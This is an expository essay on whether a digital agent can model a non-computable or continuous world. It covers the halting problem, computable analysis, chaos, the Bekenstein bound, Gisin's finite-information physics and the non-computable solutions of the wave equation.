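# Can a computer model a world that is not computable? Non-computable laws, uncountable states and the use of partial models

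## Computable functions, uncountable sets and what it means to model a world

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a fixed, step-by-step procedure can solve. It took shape in the 1930s, before electronic computers existed, and its best-known results show that no program can compute certain well-defined functions, even with unlimited time and memory. Physics usually describes the world with real numbers, and there are far more real numbers than programs. A digital agent, meaning any system that chooses its actions by running programs on finite memory, may therefore live in a world that its programs cannot reproduce, and might be expected to act badly because its model is defective.

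That argument uses the words "computable" and "model" in more than one sense, so the definitions come first.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

The standard definition of a program goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he reduced the work of a human clerk calculating on paper to the operations of a simple machine. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or marked with one symbol from a finite alphabet. At any moment the machine is in one of finitely many internal states and scans a single square. A finite table of instructions determines its next step. *Hypercomputation*, a survey by the philosopher Toby Ord of hypothetical machines stronger than Turing's, gives a version in which each instruction specifies the symbol to look for, the symbol to write in its place,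 the direction to move and the state to enter. When no instruction applies, the machine halts, and the contents of the tape are its output. The tape is endless, but a machine that halts uses only a finite stretch of it.

A Turing machine's table of rules is its program. A function is computable if some program, given any input in the function's domain, returns the function's value after finitely many steps. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine from its own tape and then does what that machine would do. A modern computer is in effect a universal machine with a limited tape. The limit can only reduce what it can compute, so if no Turing machine can compute a function, neither can a laptop or a data centre.

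The halting problem supplies such a function. The problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. If some program H did this correctly in every case, a programmer could use H to write a second program, D. D takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. H is wrong in this case, so no program can decide every case correctly.

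(Turing usually gets the credit for this. His own proof dealt with a neighbouring question, whether a machine will go on printing digits for ever, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) traces the halting problem itself to the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s.)

An undecidable question is a family of yes/no questions for which no single program always halts with the right answer. Individual questions in the family can be easy. To find out whether a program P halts, another program can run P and report when it stops. This gives the right answer whenever the answer is yes, but never gives an answer when it is no. For any finite set of halting questions, some program answers all of them correctly by looking up the answers in a stored table, but no single method can fill in the table for every such set.

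### More numbers than programs

A set is countable if its members can be put in a list, with each member at some finite position. Programs are countable because each is a finite string over a finite alphabet. Turing made this concrete by coding each machine's table of instructions as a whole number. The machine that prints 010101… for ever gets a 47-digit number beginning 31332531.

No list can contain every function from whole numbers to whole numbers. Given any list of such functions f₁, f₂, f₃, …, define a new function by g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. It differs from each fₙ at the input n, so it is not on the list. The same method, applied to the digits of decimals, shows that no list contains all the real numbers, a fact that Georg Cantor first proved in 1874. There are as many of these functions as there are real numbers, and a set of this size is said to have "continuum-many" members.

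Since there are only countably many programs, almost every function and almost every real number has no program that computes it. Most numbers that people write down, such as fractions, π and e, are computable reals, meaning that a program can print their digits to any length. The counting argument does not identify a particular function that no program computes, but the halting problem provides one.

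The computable sequences of digits are countable, so a list of them exists, but Turing showed that no program can print it. The program would have to pick out, from all possible machine tables, the ones that go on printing digits forever, and no program can do that. This is why Cantor's diagonal method cannot be used to compute a sequence that is missing from the list.

### Four things called modelling

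*The Computable Universe Hypothesis* (Szudzik, 2012) starts from a common formalisation of a physical model as a set of states, with a function for each observable quantity that gives its value in each state. In one example, the Earth moves around a circular orbit at uniform speed, so after 2.25 years it is at 90 degrees. The real orbit is slightly elliptical, and the Earth's actual angle differs from the model's by up to about 2 degrees. Szudzik then replaces the exact angle with ten arcs, each 43.2 degrees wide and overlapping its neighbours by 7.2 degrees, and treats time in the same coarse way. The overlap is larger than the error, and the coarse model agrees with every reading that equally coarse instruments would give. Whether a program "models" the Earth's orbit therefore depends on what "models" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

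Exact emulation means reproducing every state that a system passes through, without error. The physicist Richard Feynman wanted this when he asked for a computer that would do "exactly the same as nature", which Wolman (2015) discusses in *Simulation Quantization*. Feynman distinguished this from solving equations numerically, where the program only has to stay within a stated tolerance, such as a tenth of a degree. Much of what is called emulation meets a looser standard than Feynman's. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, which Wolman also cites, only requires a computer to mimic a system's internal causal workings "at some suitable level of description".

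Predicting probabilities is a separate task from predicting outcomes. A program may give exactly the right chance that a radioactive atom will decay within the hour without predicting whether it will. On Wolman's reading, the physicist David Deutsch's notion of "perfect simulation" also concerns probabilities, because it requires the computer to match the system's distributions of inputs and outputs but not its internal motions.

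The remaining achievement is answering one question about the system. This can be much easier than emulation. For example, we can know that a marble released inside a bowl will end up at the bottom without computing its path. It can also be harder. A computer can emulate any Turing machine exactly for as many steps as its memory allows, but no program can decide for every Turing machine whether it will halt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes the thesis that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy from the stronger "Total thesis" that a Turing machine can also calculate every physical aspect of every system's behaviour. The universal Turing machine is a counterexample to the Total thesis if a device with an endless tape counts as a physical system.

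### Three obstacles

Discussions of what computers cannot model often run together three different difficulties.

- Uncountably many states: a particle on a line can sit at any of continuum-many points.
- A law that is not computable: a lamp lights up in the nth second exactly when the nth entry on a fixed list of programs and inputs is one that halts.
- An undecidable question about a computable law: no program can tell, for every starting tape, whether a universal Turing machine will halt.

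None of these implies the others. The particle may obey a very simple law, such as staying where it is. The lamp's world has countably many states, because it consists only of a clock and a lamp that is on or off, but no program can compute its rule. That rule makes the lamp a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that answers every instance of the halting problem correctly. The universal machine has countably many states and a law that fits on a page. Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to other questions about what programs compute, belongs with this last case.

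The remedies differ accordingly. Rounding the particle's position to a millimetre may be harmless, but with the lamp there is nothing to round. Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Undecidability in Physics* that undecidable questions always contain a hidden infinity, whether of instances, particles or precision, because a program can settle any finite problem by going through the possible solutions. This raises the question of whether an agent ever faces the infinite version.

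### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the case against the digital agent runs as follows.

1. The world has non-computable or uncountable features.
2. A digital agent can represent only finite, computable descriptions.
3. So the agent cannot emulate the world exactly.
4. Good decisions require exact emulation.
5. So the agent cannot decide well.

Steps 3 and 4 are separate claims and need separate evidence. Step 3 is about what a program can reproduce, which mathematics can often settle once someone has specified the world. Step 4 is about what a decision needs, and the theorems on halting and counting are irrelevant to that. Read literally, step 4 is false. Even if the Earth's exact position is a real number that no program can print, a farmer who knows only which of Szudzik's ten arcs the Earth is in can still sow in spring. The farmer is using a partial model, a description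 that covers only some region, time span, level of detail or set of features of the world.

A defender of the argument can make the weaker claim that some decisions need more than any partial model supplies, which is harder to dismiss. An agent that has to bet on the lamp every second forever cannot win every bet by running a program, even with a more accurate model of the lamp. The remaining question is how closely real decisions resemble the farmer's or the gambler's.

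Continuum-many states or a non-computable law can support step 3, but an undecidable question cannot. A world can have undecidable questions and still be emulated exactly, as the universal machine shows. Anyone who argues from undecidability needs a different third step, that the agent cannot answer every question about its world, and a fourth step that follows from it.

Step 2 is also not obviously specific to machines. Turing limited his machine to finitely many internal states because human memory is limited, and a human planner who works by rule with written symbols also has only finite descriptions. Someone who thinks the argument applies to computers but not to people has to add a claim about physics, that human brains do something no Turing machine can do.

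### Two Church-Turing theses

Step 1 is also partly a claim about physics. People sometimes try to refute it by citing the Church-Turing thesis, but two theses go by that name, and the well-established one does not help refute Step 1.

The original thesis, proposed independently by Alonzo Church and Turing in 1936, holds that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a person could work out by an effective method. An effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives its result in finitely many steps, and can be carried out with pencil and paper and without ingenuity. The main evidence is that several quite different attempts to define such methods, including Church's lambda calculus and Turing's machines, yielded the same functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this agreement concerns what a human clerk could calculate, and uses the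 term "equivalence fallacy" for the mistake of treating it as evidence about every possible machine.

The physical Church-Turing thesis is the claim that no physical process computes anything a Turing machine cannot. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) states that a function is physically calculable if and only if a deterministic Turing machine computes it. Deutsch and the physicist Stephen Wolfram each published a broader version in 1985, about simulating physical systems in general. Deutsch recognized that if classical physics is true, a Turing machine cannot simulate every physical system perfectly, because classical states form a continuum and the machine's states do not. A later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, therefore requires only that every finite physical system can be simulated to any specified degree of accuracy. If this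 version is correct and the world has continuum-many states, Step 3 holds, but a Turing machine can still approximate every finite system as closely as we like.

Logic alone cannot establish the physical thesis. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the name "Zeno machine" for a machine that takes one minute for its first operation, half a minute for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. It completes infinitely many operations in two minutes, so it could write 0 on a square, simulate any program, and change the 0 to 1 if the program halts. After two minutes, the square would show whether the program halts. This description contains no contradiction, so if no such machine can exist, the reason lies in the laws of nature. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* therefore classes the physical thesis as an empirical claim that needs inductive support.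 It adds that certain relativistic spacetimes would refute the thesis if they were physically possible.

Researchers dispute how much support the thesis has. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) mentions a proposal to adopt it as an axiom of physics, much as physicists turned repeated failures to build a perpetual motion machine into the second law of thermodynamics. Ord thinks the evidence is weak, because the failure of able people to design a stronger machine shows at most that the problem is hard. The distinction between the two theses can also be challenged, since *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?* (2012) counts even the original as an empirical principle, one that programmers test whenever they try to turn an explicit procedure into code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it an open question whether the version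 about simulation to any specified accuracy is true.

Evidence against the physical thesis would also be hard to gather. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports an argument that, even if someone built a device that computed a non-computable function, nobody could verify that it did so. One reason is that, for any finite record of the device's outputs, some program could print the same record. Observations alone therefore cannot show that a law of nature is non-computable. The case would have to come from a physical theory that implies such a law and is trusted on other grounds.

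## Worlds with continuum-many states

A digital agent has no finite name for most of the positions a particle on a line can have. Engineers still compute with lengths, angles and temperatures every day. Computable analysis, the branch of mathematics that extends Turing's theory from whole numbers to real numbers, explains how they can do so and which questions a computer cannot answer.

### Real numbers as streams of approximations

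Turing's original definition of computable reals relied on printed digits. He amended it in 1937 because of a problem that *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) illustrates. Suppose a program approximates an unknown number r with a list of fractions, the i-th within 2⁻ⁱ of r, and the list begins 1/2, 1/2, 1/2. The first binary digit of r is 0 if r is slightly below 1/2 and 1 if r is slightly above. However long the run of halves, r could still be on either side. Any number that a program can approximate in this way also has some program that prints its digits, so the amendment did not change which numbers count as computable. But no single program can convert every list of approximations into digits, so a program that takes real numbers as input does better to work with approximations.

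Decimal notation has the same defect. *Introduction to exact numerical computation* (Escardó, 2000) considers a program that multiplies 0.333… by three, reading from the left. As long as the program reads 3s, it cannot determine whether the answer begins with 0 or 1. One solution, which Cauchy proposed in 1840, is to allow negative digits. The program writes "1." straight away, and if the input begins 0.30, it writes −1 in the next place, making the output 0.9.

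Computable analysis represents a real number x by a stream of fractions q₀, q₁, q₂, … with qᵢ within 2⁻ⁱ of x. This error bound is needed because a program can generate a sequence of fractions whose limit no program can compute. Ernst Specker constructed a rising sequence of this kind in 1949. One way to get such a sequence is to number all programs from 1, run them side by side, and add 2⁻ᵏ to a running total whenever program k halts. The total rises towards a limit of at most 1, but nobody can calculate how close it is at a given moment, because programs that are still running may yet halt.

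A program computes a function f on the real numbers if it can take any stream for x, together with a requested accuracy 2⁻ⁿ, and return a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of f(x). Braverman and Cook (2008), in *Computing over the Reals*, show how to do this for eˣ with x between −1 and 1. The program adds the first n + 1 terms of the series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …. When n is at least 4, the missing terms total less than half the permitted error. To keep the remaining errors within the other half, the program needs x to within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺⁴⁾. For an answer within 2⁻¹⁰, it therefore uses eleven terms and an approximation of x within 2⁻¹⁴, and it does not use the rest of the stream. If the output then goes into another calculation, x must be known more accurately. For e raised to the power eˣ − 1, Braverman and Cook need x to within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺⁸⁾.

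The Polish logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk gave several equivalent descriptions of these functions in the 1950s. In one of them, a program takes an interval with rational endpoints and returns another, and as the input interval shrinks around x, the output interval shrinks around f(x). This resembles laboratory practice, where a measurement gives a range for a quantity and a calculation gives a range for the result.

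Klaus Weihrauch and others later extended the theory to objects such as curves and regions of the plane. Their basic device is the Type-2 machine, a Turing machine that reads an endless input tape and can write an endless output tape. As *Turing machines on represented sets, a model of computation for Analysis* (2011) points out, there are as many infinite strings of symbols as real numbers, so they can name continuum-many objects. A single finite program can then act on all of them. An agent's instruments supply digits of the actual state as it needs them, so it does not need to store a separate description of every possible state.

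### Every computable function is continuous

A program can compute a function f in this way at every point of an interval only if f is continuous on that interval, meaning that the change in f(x) can be made as small as desired by making the change in x small enough. *Variants of Solovay reducibility* (2024) states the theorem in this form and cites Weihrauch as its source.

To prove this, we run the program to get f(x) to within 2⁻ⁿ. Since it halts, it reads only finitely many approximations to x. Any number x′ close enough to x is also within the guaranteed error of each of those approximations, so a stream for x′ could begin with the same ones, and the program would then return the same fraction. That fraction is within 2⁻ⁿ of both f(x) and f(x′), so they are less than 2 × 2⁻ⁿ apart.

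A program therefore cannot apply an exact threshold to an arbitrary real number. Take the function that equals 0 when x is negative and 1 otherwise. If x is 0, every approximation is also consistent with a slightly negative x, and Braverman and Cook note that no finite accuracy in x is enough to compute the answer even to within 1/3. Testing whether two quantities are equal fails for the same reason. If they differ, good enough approximations will show that they do and which is larger, but if they are equal, no approximation can confirm it.

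Equality remains undecidable even when the agent can inspect a program that generates x as well as the program's output. Émile Borel suspected this difficulty around 1912, and H. Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that no program decides equality for computable reals. To see why, let x_P be 2⁻ᵏ if a program P halts at step k, and 0 if P never halts. This is a computable real, because running P for n steps gives its value to within 2⁻ⁿ. A program that could test whether x_P equals 0 for any P would solve the halting problem.

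A halting oracle would settle that last question by determining whether P stops. It would not help with a stream from a measuring instrument. *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* reports that giving Turing machines oracles does not make discontinuous functions computable. The obstacle is that any answer has to rest on finitely many readings, which is also true for a human with a ruler.

The theorem may seem to exclude too much. Braverman and Cook concede that the threshold function, which it rules out, does not look hard. They suggest that one could also call a function computable when a program can plot its graph to any resolution, and the threshold function meets that definition. A rival theory, due to Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale, assumes machines that hold exact real numbers and compare them in one step. Thresholds are trivial for such machines, but eˣ is not computable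 without further adjustments, and no physical memory holds an exact real number. The stream definition seems right for an agent with finite memory.

In practice the loss is small if the agent can tolerate a margin of error. No thermostat can switch on exactly when the temperature is below 20 degrees. But it can report either "below 20.1" or "above 19.9", whichever it can confirm, and a reading accurate to within 0.05 degrees always confirms at least one of them. When the temperature is close to 20, two readings of it may lead to different reports. An agent can use the same method to choose between two options of nearly equal value.

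Other discontinuities come from the notation. In the circular-orbit model that Szudzik discusses, the Earth's angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0 once a year, and this jump prevents a program from computing the angle near the turn of the year. Representing angles as points on a circle removes the jump, because 360 and 0 degrees are the same direction, and a program can then compute the angle throughout the year.

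### The doubling map

The physicist Nicolas Gisin uses a toy system in *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (Gisin, 2018) that can help show what problems an uncountable set of states causes even when the law is very simple. The system's state is a number x between 0 and 1. At each time step x doubles, and if the result is 1 or more, the whole-number part is dropped. This rule is called the doubling map and is written x → 2x mod 1. In binary notation, it shifts every digit one place to the left and discards the first, so that 0.1011… becomes 0.011…. The law is continuous if 0 and 1 are treated as the same point on a circle, which removes the apparent jump at x = 1/2, as it did for Szudzik's angles. A very short program can compute it.

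From x = 1/3, the state alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and a program can print the whole history. Another starting point has 1 as its nth binary digit if the nth program on some fixed list halts, and 0 if it does not. From there, a record of whether the state is in the left half of the interval (first digit 0) or the right half (first digit 1) at each step lists the answers to the halting problem in order, so no program can print it. The lamp produced the same sequence through a non-computable law, but the law here only brings the digits of the starting point to the front one at a time.

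Almost every real number is non-computable, so for almost every starting value, no program that works from a finite description can emulate the doubling map forever.

How far ahead an agent can forecast depends on how precisely it has measured x. Suppose it has measured the first 30 binary digits, and so knows x to within 2⁻³⁰. After 20 steps the first 20 digits are gone, and the ten remaining known digits fix the position to within 2⁻¹⁰, or about a thousandth of the interval. After 30 steps the agent knows nothing about the position, because it measured no further digits. The non-computability of the history does not make the forecast less accurate over the first 20 steps. The figures are the same for the halting number as for a computable start, unless the agent has some way of knowing which number it is.

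A careless program can also produce a qualitatively wrong forecast. If it stores x as 53 binary digits and fills the places vacated at each step with zeros, its value of x reaches 0 after at most 53 steps and stays there, while the real point keeps moving.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

The doubling map is a simple case of chaos, in which small differences between two states grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. The rate of growth is the Lyapunov exponent λ. An initial error δ becomes roughly δe^(λt) after time t, so if the agent can tolerate an error of Δ, its forecasts remain useful until about

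T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

For the doubling map, errors double at each step, so λ is ln 2. With δ = 2⁻³⁰ and Δ = 2⁻¹⁰, the formula gives the same 20 steps. In most systems λ is an average, because errors grow faster in some states than in others. The formula also assumes that the agent knows the law exactly.

Prediction time grows only logarithmically with measurement precision. Measuring a million times more finely adds ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 13.8/λ, however precise the original measurement was. In the doubling map, this is about 20 steps.

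| Starting position known to within about | Binary digits | Steps forecast to within a millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| A nanometre | 30 | 20 |
| The width of a proton | 49 | 39 |
| The Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m) | 116 | 106 |

Physicists expect ordinary notions of distance to fail at the Planck length. Nobody can measure that finely. If the system takes one step per second, even such a measurement would support a forecast of less than two minutes.

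Escardó's tutorial follows the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), from x = 0.671875, using two standard number formats that store 24 and 53 binary digits. After 60 steps both give a value near 0.93, but the agreement is a coincidence, since exact arithmetic gives 0.315. The Lyapunov exponent of this map is also ln 2, so each step should lose about one binary digit of accuracy on average. His tables support this, with the error first exceeding 0.1 at step 25 in the 24-digit calculation and at step 58 in the 53-digit one. Escardó's exact program, which adjusts the number of digits as it runs, produced six correct decimals for step 60 in a fraction of a second and could continue to about step 250 on his computer. It could always use more digits of the starting value because that value was an exact fraction, 43/64, whereas no method of arithmetic can recover digits that an instrument did not measure.

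Chaos is consistent with the continuity theorem. The theorem guarantees that some finite accuracy in the starting state is enough for any forecast at any fixed time. In a chaotic system, the accuracy required soon exceeds what any instrument delivers as the forecast extends further ahead.

Forecasting a regular system requires a much less precise starting state than forecasting a chaotic one. Gisin gives the examples of clocks and a single planet orbiting its sun, and holds that forecasting them to a given precision requires only a starting state of that precision. This slightly understates the precision needed, because a small error in a planet's speed produces an error in its position that grows over successive orbits. But the position error grows only in proportion to time, so measuring the speed a million times more precisely lengthens the forecast about a million times. In chaotic systems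 such as the weather, the forecast horizon applies to individual histories and need not prevent an agent from working out long-run statistics, as Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2018) point out in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*.

### How many states a finite region can have

So far the continuum has been an assumption about the world. One reason to doubt it comes from black hole physics. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a ceiling on the entropy of any object that fits inside a sphere of radius R and has total energy E. Expressed as information, the ceiling is

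number of bits ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. The energy includes the object's mass, by way of E = mc². For one kilogram within a radius of 0.1 metres, this comes to about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. If the bound holds, no measurement could tell apart with certainty more than 2 to the power 2.6 × 10⁴² states of such an object, which is a finite number, though far beyond anything an agent could search through. Estimates for actual devices are lower. *Simulation Inferences* quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd's figure of about 10³¹ bits for a computer of one kilogram and one litre at the limits that physics sets.

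Bekenstein derived the bound by imagining an object being lowered into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from view while the black hole grows, and he required the growth to at least make up for the loss, to preserve a generalised second law of thermodynamics. William Unruh and Robert Wald replied that radiation near the black hole would buoy the object up and uphold the second law without the bound. The formula also assumes an isolated object whose own gravity is weak, so it does not cover an infinite universe. Everyday objects are too far below the bound to test it.

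Even if the bound is correct, it limits how many states a measurement can tell apart, and there may be more states than that. For example, the qubit, the simplest quantum system, has continuum-many pure states (those that quantum theory describes as fully as it can), one for each point on the surface of a sphere. But a standard measurement returns only 0 or 1. For a state at angle θ from the north pole, the chance of a 0 is cos²(θ/2).

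Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that a single qubit yields at most one bit of information about a message encoded in it, whatever measurement the receiver makes, and that n qubits yield at most n bits. If the sender and receiver already share a second, entangled qubit, the limit is two bits per qubit sent. A sender can therefore encode a long message in θ by choosing one of a million angles, but the receiver cannot recover it from one qubit. With many qubits in the same state, the receiver can estimate θ from the proportion of 0s. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of qubits, so each extra binary digit of θ requires four times as many qubits, and 30 digits require on the order of 10¹⁸.

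The unread digits of θ have little effect on an agent's predictions of the qubit's behaviour. An error of ε radians in θ changes the probability of measuring 0 by at most ε/2. Such errors also do not grow over time, because the law governing an isolated quantum system preserves the overlap between any two of its states. An agent that knows the law and has θ to three decimals now can therefore give the probabilities for a much later measurement about as accurately as for an immediate one.

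### Whether the remaining digits exist

Gisin goes further and argues that only finitely many digits of a physical quantity have definite values at any time. A typical real number contains infinitely many bits of information, in the sense that no finite program generates its digits, but he argues that a finite volume of space can hold only finitely many bits. He cites Bekenstein's bound but thinks it is enough to note that every bit anyone has ever stored takes up some room. If he is right, the position of a marble's centre would not be given by three real numbers, and the billionth digit of its coordinates would have no value at present.

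He then keeps the equations of classical physics but drops the real-valued starting conditions. This changes no predictions for a clock or a lone planet, but in the doubling map, the digit that will decide the point's position after a billion steps does not exist yet. Without new digits, the state would run out of them, like the program that filled the gaps with zeros. In *Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics* (2020), Gisin has fresh random bits enter as time passes, which gives classical physics an open future. He regards the result as equivalent in practice to the randomness hidden in the usual theory's starting conditions. *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026) restates the view that one present state leads to several physically possible futures after enough Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is 1/λ).

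Gisin admits that classical physics gives no natural boundary between the determined digits and the undetermined ones. He adds that anyone who looks for one in a real object encounters quantum physics first.

In *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, Kwok (2020) makes a different objection. In *Physics without Determinism* (2019), Gisin and Flavio Del Santo say the standard view assumes that every quantity has an actual value with all its infinitely many digits. Kwok calls this a straw man. A pencil has one definite length, but the number that expresses it depends on whether we measure in inches or centimetres, so it is odd to treat any of these numbers as physically real. A determinist only has to claim that the length itself is definite.

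That seems right, but its reach may be limited. The ratio of the pencil's length to another pencil's is the same in any unit, and if both lengths are perfectly definite, so is every digit of the ratio. Kwok leaves open whether infinite information returns in this or a similar way.

The qubit is a stronger objection to Gisin's argument. His evidence about storage concerns information that someone can write into a region and read out again, as does Bekenstein's bound. Measuring a qubit yields one bit, yet quantum theory describes the qubit with a continuous angle. If that angle is a feature of the qubit itself, then a small region can have continuum-many states even though the information anyone can extract from it is finite, so finite storage does not imply finitely many digits. The objection is weaker for those who take the quantum state to be only a summary of what an observer should expect.

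Gisin accepts that nothing observable forces his conclusion, because one can always add the real numbers back as hidden variables and make the theory deterministic again. He compares this to Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles have exact positions that nobody can fully discover. He finds it inconsistent that most physicists reject those positions but accept infinitely many unreadable digits in classical physics.

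In practice, an agent should act the same way on either view. Suppose it has measured 30 digits of the doubling map's state, has no other information, and must bet on which half of the interval the point will be in after 40 steps. On the standard view, the digit that decides the bet already has a value that the agent cannot find out, while on Gisin's view it has no value yet. In both cases, the agent should accept nothing worse than even odds.

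## Worlds whose laws are not computable

A short program can carry out every step of the doubling map, so its non-computable histories come from the starting point. A law is itself non-computable if no single program can take a stream of approximations to any present state and return a stream for the next one. The threshold function would be such a law, although every state would still have a computable successor, 0 or 1. A law that turned some computable state into a non-computable one would be more serious. An agent could then have a program that generates the present state to any accuracy and still be unable to compute the next state. The best-known candidate from physics is the wave equation.

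### The wave equation

The three-dimensional wave equation describes, among other things, sound in still air. In units where waves travel at speed 1, it is

∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z²,

where u is the height of the wave (for sound, the pressure above or below normal). The initial height at every point, together with its initial rate of change, determines the wave at all later times. Richards and Pour-El (1981), in *The wave equation with computable initial data*, constructed a wave that starts from rest with a computable height, and whose height one time unit later is not computable.

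Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*, use a version in which the mechanism is easy to see. The initial wave fills a spherical shell between the radii π and 3π, and its height q(r) depends only on the distance r from the centre. Whatever reaches the centre at time t started at distance t. To find the height there, one averages the initial height over the sphere of radius t, multiplies by t, and takes the rate of change with respect to t. The average is q(t), so the height at the centre is

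u = q(t) + t · q′(t).

The slope q′ of the initial wave therefore contributes to the height at the centre. John Myhill proved in 1971 that the slope of a computable function need not be computable.

For example, we can number all programs from 1 and, for each program k that halts, say at step s, add the ripple 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ˢ⁾ sin(2ˢ(r − 2π)) to the initial wave. We can compute the total height of the ripples to within 2⁻ⁿ by running the first n programs for n steps each and adding up the ripples of those that have halted, because all the other ripples together are at most 2⁻ⁿ high. But at r = 2π each ripple has slope 2⁻ᵏ, however late its program halts. The total slope there is therefore the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all halting programs, which is the non-computable number S from the discussion of Specker's sequences. Fading the ripples out towards the edges of the shell does not change this slope. The ripples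 all have height 0 at r = 2π, so at time 2π the height at the centre is 2πS.

The ripples quickly become very fine. If the unit of length is a metre, the ripple of a program that halts at step 36 has a wavelength shorter than the width of an atom, and at step 119 the wavelength is below the Planck length. No real medium obeys the wave equation at such scales. Air could carry only the ripples of programs that halt within a few dozen steps, and a computer can identify those programs by running them.

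Pour-El and Zhong (1997), in *The Wave Equation with Computable Initial Data*, found that a wave can be non-computable in every neighbourhood of every point of a region, so the result does not depend on the centre of the shell.

### Slopes and energy

The example depends on the initial wave having a continuous slope but no further smoothness. If the slope changed by at most M per unit of distance, a program could compute it from the heights at two points a small distance h apart, with an error of at most Mh/2. The wave in the example has no such limit because the ripples of late-halting programs bend too sharply.

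Weihrauch and Zhong replied in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* (1999). They proved that a program can compute the later height of any such wave from approximations to its initial heights and slopes. A program cannot apply this result step after step, because the input includes slopes and the output does not. Their second result solves this problem by measuring the distance between two waves with Sobolev norms, which account for slopes throughout space much as a wave's energy does. The input and output are then of the same kind, and the step from one to the other is computable.

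A general theorem, which Hertling's *Computable Analysis via Representations* credits to Pour-El and Richards, explains why the choice of measure matters so much. It covers a broad class of linear operations. An operation is bounded if it can enlarge its input by at most some fixed factor. Bounded operations turn computable inputs into computable outputs, while an unbounded one turns at least one computable input into a non-computable output. If we measure waves by their greatest height, the wave equation is unbounded, because a ripple of height 2⁻ˢ and slope 1 can produce a height of 2π at the centre. If we measure them by energy, the factor is 1, because the difference between two waves is itself a wave and its energy stays constant.

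Both results can hold for the same wave because a tall peak at the centre can carry almost no energy if it is narrow enough. A program that works with energy can compute the average height over any small ball around the centre, but not the height at the central point. A microphone has some width and responds to something like this average, so energy seems the better measure for an agent with real instruments. The original theorem is still relevant to an agent that records only heights and needs to predict the height at a single point. Even when the wave is computable, such an agent cannot reliably predict that height, because ripples too low for it to detect could produce a large peak there.

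Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, considers three ways to use the effect to build a computer that can compute things a Turing machine cannot. The first is to produce the initial wave of Pour-El and Richards exactly, which would take infinitely many measurements. The second is to produce a series of initial waves that match its height more and more closely, but the later waves they produce need not converge. The third is to match the slopes too. The later waves would then approach the non-computable result, but the builder would need a list of the correct slopes, which no program can supply. Weihrauch concludes that a wave computer of this sort is very unlikely, but admits that it is unclear how much one has to say to explain why an experiment is impossible.

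Boche and Pohl prove that a simulation program cannot even warn its user about bad waves. If we multiply a bad wave by a computable number λ, the result is bad when λ is above 0 and harmless when λ = 0, because then there is no wave. A program that could recognise harmless waves could therefore confirm that a real number equals 0, which is impossible. A program cannot recognise bad waves for a similar reason, because the slightest smoothing makes a bad wave harmless.

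Boche and Pohl present their results as an answer to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who asked for problems that people can solve and machines cannot. The theorems support only the part about machines. They show that no program handles every case, but they do not provide a method that people could use to do so.

### Chance

An infinite sequence of fair coin tosses is non-computable with probability one. The chance of matching the first n entries of any particular sequence is 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance of matching the whole sequence is 0. There are only countably many computable sequences, so the chance of matching any of them is also 0. If the outcomes of quantum measurements are random, non-computable sequences would be common.

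The coin's probability law is still easy to compute, since every series of n outcomes has probability 2⁻ⁿ. A program can also compute unequal probabilities. For example, Szudzik models an atom of nitrogen-13 in a detector by listing its possible histories as equally likely states. After two half-lives there are four states, and the atom has decayed in three of them, so the program gives the correct probability of 3/4.

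An agent loses nothing by being unable to compute the coin's sequence in advance. At even odds, every betting strategy has an expected gain of zero, even one that uses a halting oracle, because earlier tosses carry no information about the next one. The agent can still make good forecasts about the number of heads in many tosses. For example, 10,000 tosses will give between 4,900 and 5,100 heads about 95% of the time.

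Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that a machine with access to a fair coin cannot reliably compute any function that an ordinary Turing machine cannot. If the machine gives the right answer more than half the time, an ordinary program can follow all possible series of tosses until one answer accounts for more than half the probability.

A biased coin is different if its bias is non-computable. Suppose it lands heads with probability S, whose kth binary digit is 1 exactly when program k halts. No program can compute this probability law exactly. This hardly matters for betting, because an agent that knows S to three decimals will misjudge the expected return on an even-odds bet of one pound by at most a tenth of a penny. But the digits of S also encode the answers to the halting problem. An agent could estimate them by counting heads, but as with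 the qubit's angle, each further digit takes about four times as many tosses. At a billion tosses per second, the first 30 digits would take more than 30 years and the first 50 about 40 trillion years.

### Machines stronger than Turing's

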